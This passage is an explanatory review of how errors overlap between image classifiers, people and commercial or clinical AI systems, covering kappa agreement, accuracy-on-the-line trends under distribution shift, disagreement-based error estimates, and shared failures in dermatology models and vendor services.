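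κ can also be low when the strategy is the same. Suppose that a short-sighted person classifies a set of pictures with glasses and gets 95% right, then repeats the test without them and gets 30% right. Even if every picture missed with glasses is also missed without them, κ is only 0.04. The person has the same brain and the same knowledge of objects, and only the quality of the input has changed. A low κ between a person and a much less accurate network may have an equally simple cause.

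Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right half the time. κ then equals the share of people's answers that a network would have to copy to produce the observed agreement, whatever its accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret, but the network's accuracy still limits how high κ can be. A network with 90% accuracy could copy at most 20% of the answers, which would give a κ of 0.2.

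Noise in human answers lowers κ even when accuracies match. The earlier formulas for classifiers that share only the difficulty of images show by how much. Suppose that people and runs of a network have the same average error, and let r be the correlation between how hard each image is for people and how hard it is for the network. Then

κ(person, network) = r · √[κ(person, person) · κ(network, network)]

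With a κ of 0.33 between people and 0.7 between runs of the network, κ between people and the network would reach only 0.48 even if both found exactly the same images hard (r = 1). On the CIFAR-10 pictures, κ was about 0.1 between people and networks and 0.56 between networks. If κ between people was 0.2, for example, r would be about 0.3. Images that are hard for people would then tend to be hard for networks too, but the correlation would be much weaker than it usually is between different networks.

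The formula also shows that a network can agree with people more than people agree with each other, although Xu and colleagues treat the agreement between people as an upper limit. In the example, the network's agreement with people is 0.48, compared with 0.33 between people, because a network can find the same images hard as people in general do without making any one person's random slips. If a model is about as accurate as people but falls short of human agreement, it is therefore further from the possible maximum than a comparison with people suggests.

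## Predicting one network's accuracy and errors from others

Networks share far more failures with each other than with people, so results from existing networks should help predict how another network will do. One could try to predict its accuracy on a new test set, its error rate on unlabelled photographs, or whether it will misclassify a particular photograph. A method can predict overall accuracy well but errors on individual photographs poorly, because errors that depend on chance average out over thousands of photographs.

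### Accuracy on a new test set

Miller and colleagues compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on a shifted set. The points lay closest to a straight line on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the top end, where one percentage point can halve a network's errors. The line has the form

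Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used 50 networks to fit a line from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 on the probit scale, with slope a = 0.946 and intercept b = −0.309. The line predicts an ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scores 78.3% on ImageNet, and 43.9% for AlexNet, which scores 56.5%. Recht and colleagues had measured 67.0% and 44.0%.

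The table gives R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line on the probit scale accounts for:

| Training images | New test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collected set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
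| Satellite photographs (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs (iWildCam), networks pretrained on ImageNet | Traps in new places | 0.881 |
| The same, networks trained from scratch | Traps in new places | 0.536 |

R² is high partly because the models' accuracies differ so widely, so the largest prediction error is more informative. That error is also small on ImageNet-V2. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) report that none of 66 ImageNet networks was more than about one percentage point from a line fitted to probit-transformed accuracies. With untransformed accuracies, the largest error was 4.4 points.

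Changing a model's size, training settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Older methods without neural networks also followed the line. A model's ordinary accuracy therefore almost completely predicts its accuracy on these test sets, whatever kind of model it is. Miller and colleagues also count iWildCam among the sets with precise trends, but there the line accounts for only about half of the variation among networks trained from scratch.

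### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. Suppose that images belong to two classes, with centres at μ and −μ, and that they scatter around the centres equally in all directions with standard deviation σ. A classifier with a flat border between the classes, whose perpendicular direction is θ (with length 1), has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ and move the centres by β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

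Φ((α·θ·μ + β·θ·Δ)/(γσ))

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. Then Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy), with the same slope for every classifier. This equation has no intercept, so the theory cannot account for the intercept of −0.309 found on ImageNet-V2. It does predict one case in which classifiers would not fall on a single line. Real images vary a lot in some directions and little in others. If a shift adds equal noise in all directions, classifiers that rely on the directions with little variation lose more accuracy than others with the same old accuracy.

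To test this, Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The line also disappeared on Camelyon17, the microscope images from different hospitals, where R² was only 0.26 in Baek and colleagues' analysis.

Pretraining on other images sometimes moves a network off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the line when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite photographs. When fine-tuned on iWildCam, they followed a different line, which also depended on a training setting called weight decay. Miller and colleagues mention related work in which pretrained models gained ordinary accuracy during fine-tuning but lost some of their advantage over the usual line.

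ImageNet networks that were never trained on CIFAR-10 also lost accuracy between CIFAR-10 and the re-collected images of CIFAR-10.2, but less than the line predicts. The drop thus seems to come partly from networks learning patterns specific to the CIFAR-10 training images, and partly from the new images being harder for current methods in general.

ImageNet-A gives a much larger deviation, since CLIP did far better on it than a ResNet-101 with the same ordinary accuracy.

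### From shared failures to a line

Mania and Sra explain the linear trends by the overlap between networks' failures. For two networks, they define the dominance probability as the share of images on which the less accurate network is right and the more accurate one is wrong. Despite the name, a low dominance probability means strong dominance: at zero, the more accurate network gets every image right that the less accurate one does. The probability was below 9% for every pair of the 66 ImageNet networks and below 5% for 76% of pairs. For two networks with accuracies of 60% and 80% and independent errors, it would be 12%.

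Suppose that three networks have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and that each dominates the weaker ones. The images then fall into four groups:

| Networks that are right | Old images | New images, case A | New images, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the two better ones | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Only the best | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| None | 20% | 26% | 30% |

In case A, the two middle groups grow equally. The new accuracies are 50%, 62% and 74%, which lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. In case B, one group grows by a fifth and the other shrinks by a fifth, and the new accuracies are 50%, 62% and 70%. A line through the weakest and best networks predicts 60% for the middle one, only two points below its actual accuracy.

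The argument thus needs a second assumption, that the shift does not change the groups too unevenly. Mania and Sra require that the new share of each group on which the networks differ lies between (1 − δ₁) and (1 + δ₂) times the old share, apart from a small allowance. Without the allowance, if the networks have old accuracies μ₁ < μ₂ < μ₃, the middle one can miss the line by at most

(δ₁ + δ₂)(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁)

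With δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.2, this gives the two points of case B. The assumption does not restrict the images that all networks get right or all get wrong, because changes there shift every network's accuracy by the same amount. Accuracy can therefore fall by more than ten points on ImageNet-V2 and still follow a line.

Both assumptions are necessary. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, perfect dominance holds on both test sets, but the groups change so much that the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%. In another, the shift is no larger than the one they measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the networks make errors independently on the old images. The networks' accuracies change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle network becomes the worst.

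The explanation is incomplete for real networks. With dominance probabilities of up to 5% and the measured shift, the middle of three such networks could be up to 8.4 points off the line, but the actual networks are much closer to it. Mania and Sra do not establish why networks dominate each other, though they suggest the training data or the type of model as possible causes.

They guess that CLIP departs from the ImageNet-V2 line because its errors are unlike those of earlier networks. Results from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues make this plausible. On about 11% of the photographs, ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, was right and the slightly more accurate ResNet-50 was wrong. That share is larger than for any pair of the 66 networks.

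### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Fitting the linear trend requires labels, so it does not help much when the new photographs are unlabelled. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate error without labels. They trained two networks with the same recipe and counted how often the networks' answers differed on the unlabelled images. If both networks have an error rate e, the disagreement rate could be anything from 0 to 2e, but in their experiments it was close to e.

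They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The next table shows averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
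| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Calibration explains why two runs disagree about as often as a single run is wrong. Take all images that a share q of runs call "cat" and the remaining runs call "dog". Two runs disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). If the runs are calibrated, a share q of these images are cats. A run is wrong with probability 1 − q on the cats and q on the dogs, so its average error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.7, both are 42%. The correct label behaves like the answer of one more run, so a run disagrees with the label as often as it disagrees with another run.

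Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality between error and disagreement also holds for more than two classes and for a weaker form of calibration that averages over the classes. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between error and disagreement is at most the calibration error. This bound is loose, because for networks that differed only in their starting weights, the calibration error was 0.098 but the gap was only 0.030.

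The estimate does much worse on ImageNet. In the published figures for repeated runs from D'Amour and colleagues, disagreement is well below the actual error:

| Networks and test set | Disagreement rate | Error rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 16.0% | 24.1% | 8.1 points |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 74.1% | 23.2 points |
| BiT, ImageNet | 6.4% | 13.8% | 7.4 points |
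| BiT, ObjectNet | 25.3% | 48.0% | 22.7 points |

A ResNet-50 classifies about a quarter of ObjectNet images correctly, but estimating its accuracy from disagreement between networks would give about half.

The missing errors are photographs on which both runs give the same wrong answer. Let w be the share of these photographs and s the share on which exactly one run is right. Then

error rate − disagreement rate = w − s/2

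The estimate is therefore correct only if w equals s/2. The difference in the table is also a minimum for w, so two ResNet-50 runs must give the same wrong answer on at least 23.2% of ObjectNet photographs. On ImageNet, w can be estimated more closely. If s is 8.5%, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found for two such networks, w is about 12.4%, and on half of the photographs that one run gets wrong, the other gives the same wrong label.

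Wrong labels could explain much of the difference on ImageNet. If both runs correctly name the object in a wrongly labelled photograph, this counts as two errors and no disagreement. By Guo's count, about 6.5% of the validation photographs are wrongly labelled and counted as errors for a ResNet-50, so they could contribute up to 6.5 of the 8.1 points. Wrong labels are a much less likely explanation on ObjectNet, because its photographers knew what each object was. The runs are probably making the same real mistakes there.

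The estimate can remain accurate under a distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues tested pretrained ResNet-50 networks on PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Error and disagreement were roughly equal except when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

But one cannot know in advance under which shifts the error estimate will be reliable. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of error matters most. Checking calibration on the new images also requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

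### Using the change in agreement

Baek and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at how agreement changes between two test sets instead of at its level. They measured how often pairs of networks, including pairs with different architectures, gave the same answer on the old images and on the new ones. Whenever accuracy followed a precise line on the probit scale, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept:

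| New test images | Accuracy line: slope, intercept, R² | Agreement line: slope, intercept, R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216, 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287, 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226, 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309, 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274, 0.993 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037, 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094, 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075, 0.226 |

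One can fit the agreement line without labels for the new images, then use it to estimate a network's accuracy on them from its known accuracy on the old images. For ResNet-152, the estimate is 68.7% on ImageNet-V2, about two points too high. Shared wrong answers raise agreement on both test sets, so they distort this method less than they distort the plain disagreement rate.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement. Suppose a pair has average probit accuracy m on the old images, and probit agreement g on the old images and g′ on the new ones. Its average probit accuracy on the new images should then be g′ + a(m − g), where a is the slope of the agreement line. Each pair gives one equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy on the new images.

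The next table gives the average error of the predicted accuracies in percentage points. ATC is an earlier method that relies on each network's confidence:

| New test images | ALine-D | Plain disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 5.98 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 6.70 | 1.14 |
| Satellite photographs | 1.30 | 8.99 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 7.35 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 6.79 | 11.93 |

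ALine-D predicts accuracy much better than plain disagreement does, though ATC is slightly better than ALine-D on ImageNet-V2. If the agreement points do not lie on a line, as with iWildCam and Camelyon17, that is a sign that ALine-D's predictions are likely to be poor.

D'Amour and colleagues' figures allow a rough test on ObjectNet. A line through the agreement of the ResNet-50 and BiT runs predicts 34% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 54% for BiT, while the actual values are 26% and 52%. Disagreement alone, without the line, would have predicted 49% and 75%. This is weak evidence, because two points are too few to check whether agreement follows a line, and the ObjectNet classes are harder than the average ImageNet class.

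Baek and colleagues do not know why the two lines match, and they found the match only for neural networks. For random forests and other older methods, agreement often followed a line too, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line. The method also cannot be reliable for every shift. Relabelling the new photographs by a different rule would change accuracy but leave every network's answers, and therefore agreement, the same.

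### Images on which better networks do worse

All these methods rely on better networks also being right more often on the new images. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) built a test set on which better networks are right less often. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for CINIC-10 images that the networks classified correctly early in training but misclassified later. To avoid wrong labels, they considered only images that a fine-tuned CLIP model classified correctly. The resulting set, CIFAR-10-Neg, contains the 100 images of each class that showed this pattern most strongly.

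As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images falls by about 20 percentage points. The same happens with DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, so the result is not just chance variation in the ResNet-18 runs. For networks pretrained on ImageNet and for CLIP, accuracy on these images rises with accuracy on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10-Neg consists of images that a weaker network classifies correctly and a stronger one gets wrong. Such images are rare in ordinary test sets, which is why Mania and Sra found low dominance probabilities, but a test set made entirely of them reverses the trend. Because Kaplun and colleagues searched for extreme cases, their result shows that the trend can reverse on real images, but not how often it does so on test sets that weren't selected for this. Baek and colleagues also mention studies that found negative correlations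 between accuracy on ordinary test sets and accuracy on shifted ones.

### Errors on single images

To study single images, Kaplun and colleagues plot an image's profile, which shows how often networks classify it correctly at each level of overall accuracy. The networks come from different stages of training. They sort the profiles into four types:

- easy images, which even poor networks get right
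- hard images, which even the best networks get wrong
- compatible images, on which the chance of a correct answer is close to the networks' overall accuracy
- non-monotone images, on which better networks sometimes do worse

On one photograph of corn cobs, results do not change steadily in one direction as networks become more accurate. Weak networks classify it as a honeycomb, while somewhat better ones rule out honeycomb but are not yet confident that it is corn. Another photograph is labeled "Dalmatian" but also shows a football, and only the more accurate networks detect the ball and give the wrong answer.

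One architecture's profiles predict another's well if the two are trained similarly. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's profiles were much closer to DenseNet-121's than to those of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining made most images compatible and eliminated nearly all non-monotone profiles.

Even a perfectly known profile may not predict whether a new network will classify an image correctly. Suppose a share ε of runs misclassify the image. The best prediction for another run is "right" if ε is below one half and "wrong" if it is above, and this prediction fails with probability min(ε, 1 − ε). It fails on 2% of runs if ε is 0.02 or 0.98, but on half of them if ε is 0.5. The result on a compatible image is also hard to predict, because the image's profile adds no information beyond the network's overall accuracy.

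Even someone who knew the exact error rate ε of every photograph would mispredict whether a new run gets it right for a share of photographs between E[ε(1 − ε)] and twice that amount, where E is the average over all photographs. The larger value is the share that exactly one of two runs gets right, which is 12.8% for Jordan's ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. Between 6.4% and 12.8% of the predictions would therefore be wrong, compared with 29% if one assumed that the network is always right. Seeing the new run's results on other photographs would hardly help, because Jordan found that errors on different images are almost independent within a recipe.

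Predictions get worse when the new network was trained on different data. Using the ResNet-50's results to predict ALIGN's gives the wrong outcome for 23.0% of the photographs, barely better than the 24.5% from assuming that ALIGN is always right. The ResNet-50's results still help show which photographs ALIGN is more likely to misclassify, since ALIGN misclassifies about half of the photographs that the ResNet-50 got wrong but only 16% of those that the ResNet-50 got right.

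Results from many networks predict another network's result more reliably when they are unanimous. Other models nearly always misclassified the photographs that all 66 of Guo's networks had misclassified. This is partly because some of those photographs were mislabeled, and the prediction was less reliable for photographs with confirmed labels.

Recht and colleagues proposed a popular model of the linear trends, in which each network has a level of skill and each image a level of difficulty. The model can produce exact lines on the probit scale. Kaplun and colleagues prove that it also implies that a better network is never more likely than a worse one to fail on any image, and that images rank in the same order of difficulty for every network. The corn cobs violate the first of these predictions, so a model with a single scale of difficulty can describe average accuracy well and still be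 wrong about particular photographs.

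## Shared failures in medical and commercial systems

Someone who doubts an app's answer about a photograph of a mole can try a second app, but this helps only if the second is right where the first is wrong. Suppose two apps each label 100 photographs, one per person, as "harmless" or "suspicious", and each gets 10 wrong. If they fail on the same 10, those 10 people get the same wrong answer twice and have no sign of the error. If they have no errors in common, everyone gets at least one correct answer, and the 20 people whose answers conflict have a reason to see a doctor.

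Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, discuss the same worry about hiring and lending, where an applicant could be rejected everywhere because all employers or lenders use the same algorithm. Few people have measured how much errors overlap in medicine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that its authors know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires comparing errors on the same cases.

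### Skin lesions that five networks missed

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, studied dermatoscopic images, magnified pictures of skin lesions. They took two ResNets and three EfficientNets pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on ISIC 2019, a public collection with eight diagnoses. They trained each architecture five times, leaving out a different fifth of the collection each time, so that every image could be used to test networks that had not seen it. All five architectures misclassified the same 823 images.

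Cino and colleagues shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times to estimate how many images the networks would miss in common by chance. The shuffled errors usually coincided on 0 to 3 images. But shuffling gives every image the same chance of an error, so the test can only rule out that all images are equally hard. It doesn't show that the networks share a flaw.

A small share of hard images is enough to fail this test. In a made-up collection of 25,000 images, 5% are hard. Each of five networks misses a hard image with probability 0.9 and any other image with probability 0.09, independently of the other networks. All five would miss about 740 images, compared with about one if each network's errors were shuffled across the images.

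Cino and colleagues therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the missed images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. κ in this table compares the named diagnoses, not just whether they were right:

| | Missed by all five networks | Correct for all five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matches the reference | 29.6% | 66.2% |
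| κ between majority diagnosis and reference | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| κ among the physicians | 0.275 | 0.456 |

The physicians recognised 53% of the melanomas in the missed group and 90% in the control group. They recognised none of the 14 basal-cell carcinomas in the missed group for which they had a majority diagnosis. The mix of diseases differed between the groups, but this doesn't explain the gap. If the physicians had recognised each disease as often in the missed group as in the control group, they would have diagnosed about 70% of the missed group correctly.

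Wrong labels could also lower the physicians' agreement with the reference. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the missed images, and laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. The physicians also agreed less with one another on the missed images. That drop does not depend on the labels, so many of these images are evidently ambiguous.

Poor image quality explains only a small part of the failures, although the abstract calls it "a primary driver". The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 were among the missed images, they would make up less than a tenth of them.

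Recht and colleagues' students, by contrast, recognised 77% of the CIFAR-10 images that the largest number of classifiers missed. Those pictures usually contained enough information for a correct answer, whereas a dermatoscopic image may not. In that case, a biopsy would help the patient more than a sixth network would. The study compared the two extremes, so it is less informative about images that only some networks miss, which are the ones where a second network could help.

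### Commercial services

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, analysed an existing record of answers from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Google, Microsoft and Face++ named the emotion on photographed faces. Google, Microsoft and IBM recognised spoken commands, and Google, Amazon and Baidu judged whether texts were positive or negative. The table covers all four sets of faces and one example each of speech and text. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates:

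| Test set | Error of the best service | Missed by all three | Expected from independent errors | Share of the best service's failures that the others also miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, faces | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 54% |
| AffectNet, faces | 27.7% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 64% |
| ExpW, faces | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 67% |
| FER+, faces | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 42% |
| DIGIT, spoken digits | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 59% |
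| WAIMAI, Chinese reviews | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

When the best service misread a face, at least one of the other two was right in 33% to 58% of cases. Switching services can therefore correct some errors, but far fewer than if the errors were independent.

Emotion labels are a weak standard for judging errors. In FER+, the label is the emotion that most of ten annotators chose, so an "error" may be a defensible reading of the face. All three services failed more often on faces the annotators disagreed about. But shared failures were also more common than chance would predict on faces the annotators agreed about, so ambiguity explains at most some of them.

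Toups and colleagues also tried a baseline with two levels of difficulty. To fit the data, about a quarter of the items would need error rates around 3.5 times the average, which they consider quite extreme. It is less extreme compared with results on ImageNet, where all 13 of Meding and colleagues' networks missed the same 14.3% of the photographs. Their error rate on those photographs was therefore 100%, which is 3.2 times their average of 31%.

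### When a service improves

Toups and colleagues then looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a point from one year to the next. Items that both competitors missed made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. For example, Amazon's service gained 303 correct answers on the Chinese reviews between 2020 and 2021. It got 78 reviews right that all three services had missed, but it also began to miss 78 that the other two already missed, so the number that all three missed stayed the same.

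This is a real disappointment for the people concerned, but it isn't evidence that developers neglect them, because retraining alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose again that every run misses 10% of the images, has an even chance of missing each image in another 20%, and gets the rest right, and that three services are three such runs. Both competitors miss 62.5% of the images that one service misses. If that service retrains without becoming more accurate, it corrects none of its errors on the images that every run misses. It corrects some of its errors on the even-chance images, and both competitors missed only 25% of those.

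Differences in item difficulty would also explain why services that got worse made a disproportionate share of their new errors on items that the other services already missed.

### Two skin models and two dermatologists

Toups and colleagues compared how two models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, and two dermatologists had classified 656 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, using biopsies to determine the correct answers. The two models failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. So did the two dermatologists, by a larger margin. The dermatologists were both right on 356 photographs and both wrong on 155, which gives a κ of slightly over 0.5.

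On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected from their error rates, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap in failures did not vary significantly with skin tone. If the three skin-tone groups are similar in size, chance would typically produce a difference of at most about 2.4 points between two of them, so the models' 9.7-point gap is probably real.

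Its cause is less clear. The models can give only two answers, so two models that both tend to call lesions on dark skin benign will miss the same cancers, even if they have little else in common. Toups and colleagues left a third model out of the main analysis because it called almost every lesion benign, but a weaker tendency in the other two could have a similar effect.

The models' errors overlapped no more than expected by chance on photographs that both dermatologists classified correctly, but overlapped strongly on those that both got wrong. This fits the dermatoscopy study. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* also notes that in screening mammography, lesions that radiologists find hard are hard for AI too. Toups and colleagues warn against generalising from so few photographs and only two physicians.

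### Multimodal systems in 2026

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven current multimodal systems through their public interfaces, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. The 32 cases came from real patients, and most included X-rays. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Each system passed between 5 and 8 cases, and all seven failed on 11.

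If the seven systems failed independently, all seven would fail together on about 6 cases, and the chance of their failing together on 11 or more would be about 3%. Pairs of systems received the same verdict on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected by chance, so κ is only about 0.23.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion. Their counts are more mixed, because at least one of the seven systems passed in 21 of the 32 cases, although the best single system passed in only 8. A user would still have to work out which system was right. In 9 of those 21 cases only one system passed, so a user who followed the majority would have been wrong.

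In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems also chose the same wrong option. This is weaker evidence of a common cause than it appears, because the surgeon had taken several of the wrong options from the systems' own answers to open-ended questions of the same kind.

The cases also cannot be used to estimate how often patients meet such failures. The clinicians chose each one for a feature they expected to defeat the systems, six scenarios appear twice in different formats, and no physicians took the test for comparison. Sharma and colleagues may also sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private. Each system gave only one answer per case, so chance could also have affected the results. On the six repeated scenarios, a system's verdict changed with the question format in 38% of comparisons, more often than two different systems disagreed on an identical question.

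### Shared training data and shared base models

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether classifiers built from the same parts fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every classifier fails by the share expected if errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means there are no more shared failures than expected. The ratio can become very large when errors are rare, which makes it hard to compare accurate classifiers with inaccurate ones.

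Classifiers trained on tables of personal data, such as credit records, usually shared more failures when their training data covered the same people than when it covered different people from the same source. The difference was small and sometimes reversed, and it shrank as the training sets grew. Meding and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet agreed about as much as networks trained on the same images.

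The image experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. One network detected earrings and another necklaces, and the whole system failed a person if both networks were wrong. Bommasani and colleagues built the networks in three ways: training from scratch on CelebA, adding a simple classifier to an unchanged CLIP model, or fine-tuning all of CLIP. They expected the unchanged CLIP model to produce the most overlap because the networks using it shared the most. Instead, the networks trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by those using the unchanged CLIP model and then the fine-tuned ones.

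They suggest this is because networks trained only on CelebA learn its peculiarities, whereas CLIP learned from a much broader range of pictures. This explanation agrees with the low κ between ALIGN and an ordinary ResNet-50. The CelebA result is weaker evidence about two products that perform the same task, because the networks here answered different questions about each face.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, come closer to that situation. Their networks outlined structures in medical images, such as polyps or parts of the retina. Each consisted of a pretrained base model and a small added layer that turned its features into an outline. They scored each outline by its overlap with the reference, then correlated the scores of two networks across images. In the larger of their two comparisons, with 17 base models and five tasks, the average correlations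 were:

| What the two networks had in common | Range over the tasks |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with separately trained added layers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Different base models from one family | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Base models from different families | 0.19 to 0.65 |

The advantage of a shared base model remained after Choi and colleagues adjusted for each image's difficulty, which they estimated from the scores of other model families.

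Different base models are no guarantee of different failures, however. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole networks on one retinal task, the average correlation between networks with different origins rose from 0.31 to as much as 0.66. Training on the same medical images had made them more alike. They also converted correlated failures into an equivalent number of independent models:

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

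where M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. Before fine-tuning, four networks with different base models were worth between 1.6 and 2.9 independent ones, depending on the task. On the retinal task, fine-tuning lowered the figure from 2.4 to about 1.7.

### What finished products leave open

Choi and colleagues knew every base model and trained the added layers themselves, so they could compare networks that shared a base model with networks that did not. But they could not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training method, because the base models differed in several of these at once. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared parts caused the overlap between commercial services, because the vendors disclose very little about their data and architectures. Three services may miss the same face because it is ambiguous,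 because they were trained on the same faces, or because one company uses another's model without disclosing it.

More elaborate statistics do not remove the problem. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When their baseline allowed for some questions being harder than others, the excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed only random forests trained on census data, the baseline treated the forests' shared weaknesses as hard cases, so the forests appeared unrelated. Their similarity became visible after the researchers added other kinds of model. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent errors on items of unequal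 difficulty.

This limits what an outsider can learn from three services, or even seven. An outsider can count the people whom every system fails by comparing the systems' answers to the same cases, but finding out why requires knowing how the systems were built. In another of Choi and colleagues' tests, two publicly released systems for outlining organs in CT scans, TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator, had scores that correlated at 0.976. MRSegmentator's developers had trained it partly on labels made with TotalSegmentator's help, and had published that fact. An observer who didn't know this might well blame difficult scans for the correlation.
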